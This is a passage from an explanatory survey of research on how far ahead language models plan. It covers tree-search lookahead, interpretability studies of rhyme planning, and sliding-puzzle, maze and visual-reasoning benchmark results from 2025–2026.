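FLARE stands for Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating them one at a time. At each decision a language model proposes up to eight actions, and FLARE runs sixteen simulations of up to three steps each. Inside the tree it explores the action with the highest value of

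$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m+1}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulated paths that took that action, $n$ is the number of visits to the current state, $m$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant set to 1.4. The left-hand term favours actions that have turned out well, and the square root favours actions the search has rarely tried.

A language model then scores each whole simulated path by comparing it with others. FLARE includes that score in the average value of every action along the path, so a bad ending lowers the value of the first step that led to it. Finally, FLARE carries out only the best first action and plans again from the new state, so a mistaken estimate affects one move rather than the whole plan.

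On ComplexWebQuestions, across eight combinations of model and agent software, the greedy rule averaged 59.8%, the two-step lookahead 66.5% and FLARE 71.8%. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the greedy rule in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE's remaining failures were mostly loops and stopping too soon. The maze suggests how a loop could arise. If corridor A were much longer than the distance the search covers, the walker would notice the wall only when close to it, turn back to the start, and find A as attractive as before.

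### Do language models follow the greedy rule?

In the trap experiments, the software applied the greedy rule. The experiments therefore show how the rule hurts performance, but not that a model follows it when writing its own chain of thought. They also used only text and a model much weaker than those of 2026.

Unlike the greedy rule, a written chain of thought allows the model to go back. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from the current state $s_i$ to an earlier one $s_j$, with $j<i$, after the model identifies a dead end. In the maze, the model would write that corridor A stops at a wall and return to the start to try B. If it does so before the walker moves, the mistake adds only a few lines of text.

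Training can encourage backtracking, though sometimes with drawbacks. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Detailed examples of backtracking tied the models to the search method shown and made them wordy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, then led the backtracking models to new and more efficient strategies.

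In the trap study, Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands and some reasonable-looking actions make the goal impossible. ReAct, a step-by-step agent, succeeded 61.3% of the time on its own and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any search software. On 200 tasks, the difference between that agent and ReAct with FLARE is less than one task. Training seems to have given the agent most of the benefit of FLARE's tree search.

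Success alone doesn't show how an agent chooses its moves, though. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself. They had 27 models play one another at a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where players can fill any empty square. The models received the board as text. For the fourteen models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 converted 9,696 chains of thought into trees of the moves each model considered, the replies it expected, and so on. The trees had an average depth of 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated a depth of four to six for people, but it inferred this from how they played, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

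The researchers then tried to predict each model's actual move from its tree. One rule scored the positions at the far ends of the tree and passed the results back, assuming that both players choose their best option. The other, short-sighted rule scored only the position right after each candidate move. The short-sighted rule predicted better for every model they analysed. On turns when only one rule was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

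They also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. When they cut out the final decision and everything about the chosen move, the models switched to a different move 32% to 60% of the time. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effect lowered this rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well changed the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

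This is the best evidence so far that reasoning models can write out lookahead and then choose as if they hadn't, but it is not conclusive. The restored paragraphs may have included verdicts such as "this move is strong", which the model could have reached through the deeper lookahead, so cutting the deeper paragraphs would not have removed their influence. The study also covers only one game, and most of its models date from 2025. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions might be sensible if the model's picture of the board gets less reliable with each imagined move. The short-sighted choice would then result from losing track of the state. More reasoning did help in the game. GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high reasoning than at medium, and across models the advantage came mainly from considering more candidate moves, not from looking further ahead.

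Some newer models do well on text tasks that a greedy method would probably fail. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Scores fell when the names in the tasks carried no meaning, which suggests that the models rely partly on familiar wording, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive. A correct plan doesn't prove that a model searched for it, since some planning problems can be solved by following a simple procedure.

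Results differ between models, too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on its own on four tasks from PlanBench, a test that asks for long sequences of actions. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with added software that works in a formal planning language, which brought it to 100% on three of the four tasks. Together with the four-in-a-row study, these results make the greedy rule look more like a tendency of some models on some tasks than a general feature of step-by-step reasoning.

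### Does predicting one token at a time rule out planning?

Language models are initially trained only to predict the next token, but this doesn't necessarily make them short-sighted, because the right next token often depends on what comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the next word should be "an", because the word after it is probably "accountant". Working out "accountant" first would help a model predict "an".

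Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it began the line, although they had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" in its place, the line made sense and ended in "green", but no longer rhymed.

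Later studies found that many models choose a rhyme early, but reached different conclusions about how much the choice shapes the words before the rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed a model's internal state at the end of the first line to push it towards another rhyme, which changed both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. To check that the lead-up suited the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

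*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a stricter test to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Pushing the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the last word, but the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models did plan over shorter distances. On the "accountant" task, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", but strengthening the internal representation of "accountant" made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models choose "an" much more often.

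Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training is one reason models plan only a short way ahead. During this training, the model always receives the correct text so far, even after a bad prediction. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an". Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because it makes the model continue from its own output. Earlier experiments in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) suggested that small models mostly predict later words using information they were computing for the current word anyway, but that computing information specifically for later words becomes more important as models grow.

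*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead models can look without writing anything down. The task is a simplified maze in which several corridors of equal length lead out from a starting point, and the model has to name the first square of the corridor that ends at the target. Nothing near the start distinguishes the corridors, so a model can beat chance only by tracing the connections. Tiny models trained from scratch managed three steps, GPT-4o managed five after further training, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) managed seven with its reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt. Each figure is the greatest depth at which the model did detectably better than guessing, which doesn't mean it was reliable there.

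When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models solved twenty-step mazes, the longest in the test, after only twenty training updates. Next-token training therefore doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead, but without written steps, models seem to look only a handful of moves ahead. On longer problems, most of the planning has to happen in the chain of thought, where the model can follow a corridor to its end before it commits.

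## How far ahead do current models plan on visual puzzles?

In November 2025, the best model in the 8-puzzle study solved 30% of its puzzles in one attempt. In October 2026, three models solved every sliding puzzle in a follow-up study, which used larger boards and had solutions as long as 60 moves. Both studies presented the boards as text. Models still do much worse when they have to read a puzzle from a picture, work out its rules, or avoid moves that make it unsolvable without an obvious sign.

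### Measuring a planning horizon

To measure how far ahead a model can plan, researchers need puzzles whose shortest solution they know. A program finds it by listing every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The researchers sort the puzzles by the length of the shortest solution and ask the model for its moves. They replay the moves in a simulator that rejects illegal ones, then plot the share of puzzles solved against solution length.

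The same kind of program can grade unfinished attempts. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) introduces MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates, and scores each attempt by

$$p = 1 - \frac{d(s_T)}{d(s_0)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the smallest number of actions needed to finish the maze from state $s$, $s_0$ is the start and $s_T$ is the state in which the model stopped. A model that starts 40 actions from the exit and stops 10 actions away scores 0.75. The count includes fetching keys and opening doors, so stopping beside a locked exit adds little to the score.

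In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) create puzzles whose shortest solution length is known in advance. They start from the solved board and make only moves that take a tile one square further from its solved position. After 40 such moves, the tiles' distances from their solved positions add up to 40 squares. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so no solution can take fewer than 40 moves, and reversing the moves gives a solution of exactly that length.

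Solution length is only a proxy for the planning horizon. A straight corridor of 100 squares takes 100 moves to walk, but it requires no looking ahead because there are no choices to make. The way out of the small maze with the tempting corridor takes eight moves, but looking three moves ahead is enough to make the right choice.

### Why success falls on longer puzzles

Success falls with length even for a solver that never makes a short-sighted choice. Suppose a model slips with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a slip. Its chance of completing $d$ steps is

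$$S(d) = (1-p)^d$$

A model that gets 95% of its steps right completes 10 steps without an error 60% of the time, 20 steps 36% of the time and 40 steps 13% of the time. The error could be a misread digit, a tile recorded in the wrong square or a move dropped while copying out the answer.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, drawn in text characters, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B still got steadily worse once the solution exceeded about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on long corridors. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models miscount the squares, and they use the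 formula above to explain the shape of this decline.

GPT-5-mini then wrote a formal description of each corridor and passed it to a conventional planning program, which cannot be short-sighted. This helped only modestly. The description contained a formal error in 7 of 320 runs, so most of the remaining failures occurred because the description gave the wrong corridor length and the program planned correctly for that length.

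Misreading the puzzle at the outset lowers the score even on the shortest puzzles. In *MentisOculi*, for example, models often failed at the first move.

### Sliding puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Schepanowski and Ling drew their fifty 8-puzzles from five bands of solution length, with ten in each. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Success did not fall steadily with length. With one of the prompts, GPT-5-mini solved nothing in the two shortest bands and one puzzle in the middle band. Ten puzzles per band is too few to show reliably how success varies with length, but the results don't suggest a fixed length beyond which models fail.

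When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal position it had reached. The researchers compared three kinds of help. The first presented that position as a new puzzle, the second also explained what had gone wrong, and the third also gave the minimum number of moves needed to finish. With the third kind, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%, the best result in the study. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, and both could reach that with no explanation. For these two, the benefit seems to have come from extra attempts and a correct copy of the board.

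Schepanowski and Ling blame two deficits. One is a brittle internal record of the board, which leads to illegal moves, the most common failure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other is weak heuristics (rules of thumb for choosing moves), which lead to loops and aimless play. The evidence for weak heuristics comes mainly from the test in which the researchers supplied the board and the legal moves at every turn. No model solved a puzzle in that test, and GPT-5-mini made about 47 legal moves per puzzle but ended only about six squares closer to the goal. The test was strict, however, because a run ended as soon as the model returned to an earlier position, so a model could not undo a move and continue as a person would.

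Cheng and Ling's follow-up used four-by-four boards, some with squares that no tile could enter. Each model received the starting board and goal as text and had to write a complete plan in one response, without tools. The main set has 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
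|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

On another 80 boards that need 50 or 60 moves, the top three models again solved them all, but used 71 to 99 more moves than necessary on average. Perhaps they use a dependable method, such as finishing one row at a time, instead of searching for the shortest route. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 10% and 12% of these boards.

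The middle of the table fits a constant error rate quite well. If each move carries the same risk of error, the success rate at 40 moves should be the rate at 10 moves raised to the fourth power. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's legal plans, 94.2% reached the goal at 10 moves, which predicts 78.7% at 40 moves, and the actual rate was 76.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better than predicted. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse, with 41.7% against a predicted 52.7%, so something other than a constant error rate must have hurt it on longer puzzles. The comparison is rough because the models' plans were longer than the shortest solutions.

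The failures in the 2026 study could come from poor planning, from losing track of the board, or from both. Only 2% to 5% of the plans from the four weaker models contained an illegal move, and most of their failed plans were legal but ended in the wrong position. However, a model could lose track of every numbered tile and still write a legal plan, because it gives the direction in which the gap moves and needs to know only where the gap and the walls are. In the 2025 study, a model named the tile to slide, so a mistaken record of the board soon produced an illegal move.

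Cheng and Ling's method of building boards also removes the hardest kind of choice, because every board has a solution in which each move brings a tile closer to its goal position. Their set therefore excludes the 8-puzzle in which every solution begins with a move that seems to make things worse. Their results show that the strongest models can now track a board accurately over a hundred moves or more, but provide less evidence about whether those models avoid moves that only look like progress.

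### Which mistakes spoil a solution?

In *TopoBench*, published in March 2026, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues planted errors to find out which ones make models fail. Its 900 puzzles are written as text grids and have rules that apply to the whole board, such as that a line must form a single closed loop. GPT-5-mini, the best of nine models, solved 71% of the easy puzzles and 24% of the hard ones.

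The researchers first had GPT-5-mini label 455 failed chains of thought from DeepSeek V3.2. In 32% of them, DeepSeek committed to a provably wrong position and stuck with it for at least three steps. It repeated the same reasoning in 33%, lost track of the board in 18% and broke a puzzle rule in 4%.

They then gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a correct solution, sometimes with one of these errors planted in it, and asked it to continue. The puzzles were Bridges and Undead. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the right number is visible from each edge. The table shows how much each planted error changed accuracy, in percentage points.

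| Planted error | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| Start down a wrong path | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Break a rule of the puzzle | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Corrupt the recorded boards | −7.8 (borderline) | −11.7 |
| Repeat the same reasoning | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Repetition was common but didn't hurt performance, while the rarer rule violations did. The large drop on Bridges after a wrong start suggests that the model had trouble abandoning a wrong path. Part of that drop, though, came from losing the head start that the correct opening had given the model. The experiment also can't show why a model would choose the wrong path.

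Maniparambil and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, on Bridges at least, the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning with them. In one test, a program tracked the board for DeepSeek V3.2 and reported how many bridges each island still needed, which moves were legal and which islands were connected. The model's score on fifty hard puzzles rose from 40% to 50%. The gain is only five puzzles, and listing the legal moves spares the model some of the reasoning as well as the work of reading the grid.

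Rewriting the grids as numbers separated by commas raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges from 58.0% to 95.3%. The commas make each cell easier for the model to pick out but don't help it plan. The same change lowered scores on Undead, by 26 points for DeepSeek V3.2, so no single format suits every puzzle. None of eleven prompt variations, which included instructions to plan and examples of recovering from mistakes, significantly improved DeepSeek V3.2's results on hard Bridges puzzles.

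### Puzzles that models have to read from pictures

*Vis2State* (2026), whose main tests used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gives an example of an answer that looks short-sighted but comes from a misread picture. A player has to push a box to a flag. Reasoning step by step, the model judged the flag to be two squares below the box and proposed two pushes down. But the flag was somewhere else, and the player couldn't have pushed the box down because the square above it was a wall. The correct solution takes four pushes. When the model instead recorded the positions explicitly and ran a search over legal pushes, accuracy on this type of puzzle rose from 57% to 100%. Because this method both corrects the record of the board and supplies the lookahead, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

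The MultiNet mazes give more direct evidence that models do worse when they have to rely on the picture. In a preliminary test on fifteen mazes, three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when each picture came with a text description of the current state, and in 5 of 45 with the picture alone. The main test of fifty mazes used only pictures, so that models had to identify what each action changed without a description.

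Under these conditions, path length hardly affects the progress of newer models. It accounted for 21% of the variation in progress for Claude Opus 4.8, but 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. These last two models solved mazes that needed 77 to 89 actions, while none of the three older models solved one that needed more than 45. Wall collisions also fell, from 82% of forward moves for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

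Even so, GPT-6 Astra solved only 11 of the fifty mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 only 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes that contain a switch. To open a gate, the player has to stand on the switch, a small circle, and use the "toggle" action, but the instructions don't mention this (ARC-AGI-3 games also come without an explanation of their rules). GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up the switch 63 times and tried to toggle the gate itself, as if it were a door. Claude Opus 5.5 also repeatedly tried to pick up keys from the neighbouring square, although the player has to stand on them.

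Failing to infer a rule is different from failing to plan. A model that has not inferred what the switch does cannot plan to use it, however far ahead it looks. Some of the looping probably also comes from the harness, the software around the model, which started each query afresh and included at most three earlier pictures. For Claude Opus 5.5, 472 of 2,599 prompts were identical to the one before, so the model had no new information that could change its answer. The researchers did not test people on these mazes.

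*MindTopo* (2026), a test whose tasks include mazes, pipes and knots, shows that the strongest models can still fail at hard puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of the easy planning tasks but only 17.7% of the hard ones. People solved 99.9% of the easy tasks.

### Working out the rules

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Cipher Bench* that models have now solved most of the puzzles in collections such as *PuzzleWorld*. The researchers wrote forty new puzzles, published in November 2026, each consisting of one to three black-and-white drawings with no instructions. Models had an hour per puzzle and could write code and examine the images, but got no feedback until they submitted an answer.

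GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 26.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.7%, and the other five models stayed below 1%. The leading models earned most of their points on spatial puzzles, which involve folding, rotating or projecting shapes. GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of these, while no model scored above 13.3% in any of the other three categories. Models can therefore carry out many of the transformations that were thought to need a mental picture, at least when they can use code.

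Hong and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to plan or failed to find the rule. For ten puzzles, they wrote one hint that stated the rule and another that only described how to represent the puzzle. The table gives the combined accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Type of puzzle | No hint | How to represent it | The rule | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 38.9% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
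| Logic and planning | 3.7% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Finding a rule from examples | 0.0% | 3.7% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Outside knowledge | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| All ten puzzles | 12.2% | 16.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% |

The models could usually complete the rule-finding puzzles once they knew the rule. The exception was the logic puzzles, which are the most like planning problems. Even with both hints, the models solved them in fewer than a third of attempts. Some models found the right rule but ran out of time because they tried every combination instead of using the constraints to rule options out. Each category has only two or three puzzles in this experiment, so the exact percentages could easily change with a different selection.

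Most wrong answers came from settling too early on a rule that fitted part of the evidence. In a puzzle called Closed Stock, numbered seals stand for words, and an arrow joins two things that form a compound. One seal points to a horn and a box, which fits both SHOE (shoehorn, shoebox) and POST (posthorn, postbox). Only a final condition, that all fifteen words form a closed chain, rules out POST. A solver who chooses the first word that fits commits too early, like the walker who takes the tempting corridor. But the solver can correct the choice by checking evidence already on the page, without imagining future moves.

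### Good plans, bad clicks

Many puzzles also require a model to act through a screen, which adds another way to fail. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, May 2026) tested five models on The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s game in which the player places objects to set off a chain reaction. None of the models solved any of the six full puzzles.

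The models failed in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which the study calls "Blind Strategists", made sensible plans but clicked in the wrong places. UI-TARS 1.5, a small model trained to operate screens, and the similar-sized Qwen2.5-VL clicked accurately but made poor plans and failed to notice when they were stuck. The study calls these "Myopic Operators". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.9 on questions about causes and effects in the game, compared with 13.9 for UI-TARS, but scored 5.8 on moving and placing objects, compared with 14.8 for UI-TARS. "Myopic" here refers to weak reasoning in general, and the study did not test whether these models chose moves for their immediate appeal. Each attempt ended after ten actions, which left little room for correcting mistakes.

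Clicking is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 114 levels of six puzzle games, using only screenshots, clicks and drags. The levels are grouped into 16 objectives, most of which require completing several levels in a row. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 16, and a human player completed all of them. Seven of the ten general-purpose models completed nothing above medium difficulty, and the four models specialised for operating screens completed no objectives.

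### Moves that use up the remaining options

The most direct evidence of short-sighted choices comes from the hard levels of a game called Bolt Unscrew, the one objective that GPT-6 Astra failed. Screws hold a stack of boards in place, and the player can move a screw only into a free hole. Removing a board frees up holes. A player who fills the last free hole without releasing a board has lost, but the game shows no message, and further moves fail.

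Zhang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. On one level, the model and a known solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two free holes left. The solution's next move released three more boards, but the model filled both holes and got stuck with 20 of 24 boards attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 attempts. Across all the attempts, when one free hole was left, the models filled it three quarters of the time, which ended the level.

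A card explaining the rules of all six games raised the share of rules that GPT-5.6 Sol could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. When the researchers placed it in 24 lost positions, it recovered in only 8, usually because it assumed that a click had missed. Telling it that the board was lost raised the number of recoveries to 23. Most restarts then led to another dead end, whether or not the model kept a record of its earlier attempt.

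The human player fell into the same traps as the models, reaching a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew, a higher proportion than the models did overall. But the human adapted faster after failing. On one hard level, the human changed the opening after the first failure and succeeded on the third attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which was allowed to write code in that run, repeated the same dead end in its first five attempts and succeeded on the eighth. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient in Nut and Bolt, a game where progress is visible and the main task is keeping track of the pieces. It needed 65 changes to the stacks, while the human needed 431. These comparisons are based on only one human player.

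In 28 of 55 fatal moves in Bolt Unscrew, the model said it chose the move because it would release a board. It had looked one move ahead but predicted the wrong result, probably because it had misjudged what was holding the board. Looking further ahead would not have corrected that mistake. If the stated reasons are a fair guide, ignoring later consequences explains at most about half of the fatal moves, even in the game best suited to reveal it.

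Misreading or losing track of the puzzle's state was probably a larger problem for the models of 2025 than short-sighted choices, since they failed even in a corridor with no choices to make. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely lose track of a board given to them as text. On pictures with unexplained rules, they fail mostly because they don't find the rule. Short-sighted choices remain a weakness when a move uses up something the player will need later and nothing on the screen shows the loss.

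## Would models do better if they were handed the right drawing?

In November 2025, no model could solve more than 20% of MIRA, a set of problems designed so that a drawing would help. When the researchers supplied the drawings, the average score rose only from 12.2% to 16.3%. Newer models have gained far more from the same drawings on some tasks and nothing on others.

### How the oracle test works

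If models do badly because they don't sketch, a correct sketch should help them. In an oracle test, the experimenters make the correct intermediate picture themselves and give it to the model with the problem. They compare the score with the model's scores on the original question and picture, with and without an instruction to reason step by step in words. The version with the drawing usually includes such an instruction too, so the experimenters need to know how much of any gain comes from the instruction rather than the drawing.

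If a model does better when given the right drawing, the missing drawing was part of the problem. If it does no better, it may have misread the drawing, or the hard part may be the work that remains after the drawing is made.

A higher score with a supplied drawing can still mislead, because the drawing may contain the answer. If a maze has its route marked in red, a model can copy the route without solving the maze. A drawing can also give the model a result it would otherwise have to work out. In the tray of broken tiles, a picture of the piece after its turn would show whether it hits a neighbour, but a sentence could give the same information. To find out whether the model needed the picture or only the result, experimenters would also have to test it with the result in words.

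### A problem from MIRA

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduced MIRA, a set of 546 problems of twenty kinds, with 936 drawings that the researchers made to go with them. Some problems need one drawing, while others, such as following a die as it rolls along a path, need a sequence.

One problem shows ten blue points, ten green points and some red ones. The solver has to imagine a rubber band stretched around the blue points and another around the green points, and count the red points that lie inside both. Mathematicians call the shape inside such a band a convex hull.

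GPT-5, reasoning in words, estimated coordinates for the points and worked out which ones lay on the outside of each group. It concluded that the green shape covered nearly all of the blue one, so it checked the red points against only one sloping edge. It found that seven passed, but the correct answer is four.

In the supplied drawing, both shapes are coloured in and their overlap is the darkest area. Given this drawing, GPT-5 counted four red points. It had probably misjudged the size of the overlap before, which is easy to see in the drawing.

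But the example makes the drawings look more useful than they were. Across all the convex hull problems, GPT-5 solved 16.7% from the question alone and 20.0% with the drawings, a difference of about one problem. GPT-5.2, a newer model, did worse with them, dropping from 46.7% to 38.7%.

### What the drawings added

Zhou and colleagues first tested twenty models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and several open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the question alone, with 16.9%, and the fifteen commercial models averaged 13.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left that average unchanged and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 13.8%. Giving the models the drawings raised the commercial average to 18.0%.

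Most of that gain came from the physics problems, where the commercial models went from 20.6% to 40.0%. On abstract puzzles they went from 9.5% to 10.5%.

To test whether better instructions would help as much as drawings, Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of problem. For a clock seen in a mirror, the prompt told the model to flip the face and gave formulas for converting the time. The prompts raised the commercial models' scores by 1.4 points on average, while the drawings raised them by 4.7. They conclude that some steps need visual information that text cannot fully capture.

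That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the drawings show some of the work already done, while the prompts only explain how to do it. A fairer control would describe in words what each drawing shows, such as which points form each hull. If the description helped as much as the drawing, the model's problem would be finding the hull, whether in words or in pictures.

Models have since passed the 20% ceiling. The 2026 conference version of *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* gives task-by-task scores for four newer models. The percentages below are averages calculated from those scores, with all twenty tasks weighted equally. GPT-5 is included for comparison.

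| Model | Question alone | Asked to reason in words | With the drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6 | 20.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 16.1 | 14.6 | 27.1 |

GPT-5.2 nearly doubled its score with the drawings, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the five without them, gained less than three points.

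### Why the gain varies by task

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in percent.

| Task | GPT-5.2, question alone | GPT-5.2, with drawings | Gemini 3 Pro, question alone | Gemini 3 Pro, with drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pocket a billiard ball enters | 23.8 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 95.2 |
| Top face of a die after rolling | 26.9 | 100.0 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
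| Which of two die paths has the higher sum | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Which two shapes overlap most | 40.0 | 96.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Patterns on an unfolded cube | 19.2 | 65.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 |
| Time on a mirrored clock | 23.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Red points inside two hulls | 46.7 | 38.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Mirror image of a pattern | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| Number of cubes in a stack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
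| Fitting pieces into a square | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first six tasks account for almost all of GPT-5.2's gain, but their drawings may reveal much of the answer. If a drawing follows the ball to its pocket, or the die to its last square, the model has little left to do except read a number. In that case, the perfect scores show that GPT-5.2 could read a path it had trouble tracing on its own. They don't show that it could use a drawing as one step in a longer argument. On a third die task, which asks for the sum along a single path, GPT-5.2 reached only 15.4% with drawings, so the drawings probably leave more of the work to the model in some tasks than in others.

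Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse when given the same drawings of the rolling die. GPT-5.2 could use these drawings, so they weren't the problem. With drawings, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, improved from 7.7% to 61.5% on the comparison of two paths. Whether an oracle image helps therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and one model's failure to improve is weak evidence that a drawing is useless.

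The rows at the bottom are harder to explain. Every model scored close to zero on counting cubes, with or without drawings. Every model also failed to fit pieces into a square under every condition, but that task requires the exact coordinates of a circle on each piece, in the right order, and one wrong coordinate makes the whole answer wrong. MIRA's results tables contain no human scores, so it's difficult to tell whether these tasks show a weakness in the models or are just very strict.

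Each task has only about twenty to thirty problems, so one answer can move a score by three to five points. The largest gains are far too big to be explained this way, but many of the small rises and falls could be due to chance.

### Scores from late 2026

*VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, October 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, on 363 of MIRA's problems without supplied drawings. The model solved 33.3% when it answered directly and 37.2% when it could use image tools and write code. These scores are only roughly comparable with the ones above because the sample differs from the full set, but they are about twice the best result of November 2025.

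With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96% of the gear problems and 90% of the convex hull problems, the kind that Zhou and colleagues had used to illustrate the limits of reasoning in text. It scored 5% on counting cubes and again scored zero on fitting pieces into a square. Fewer tasks now seem to require a supplied drawing, though supplied drawings hadn't helped with the hardest ones either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is not among the strongest models of late 2026, and its scores do not show how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would do on MIRA.

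### When correct steps help unevenly

An earlier benchmark, STARE, gave similarly mixed results. In *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, Li, Bigverdi and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 4,000 items, some of which include pictures of the intermediate steps. In one group of tasks, the solver follows a series of changes to a flat or three-dimensional shape, such as a rotation and then an enlargement, and picks the result from four options. The supplied pictures show every stage except the last. In two other tasks, the solver decides whether a flat pattern folds into a cube, or whether a set of tangram pieces exactly fills a grid.

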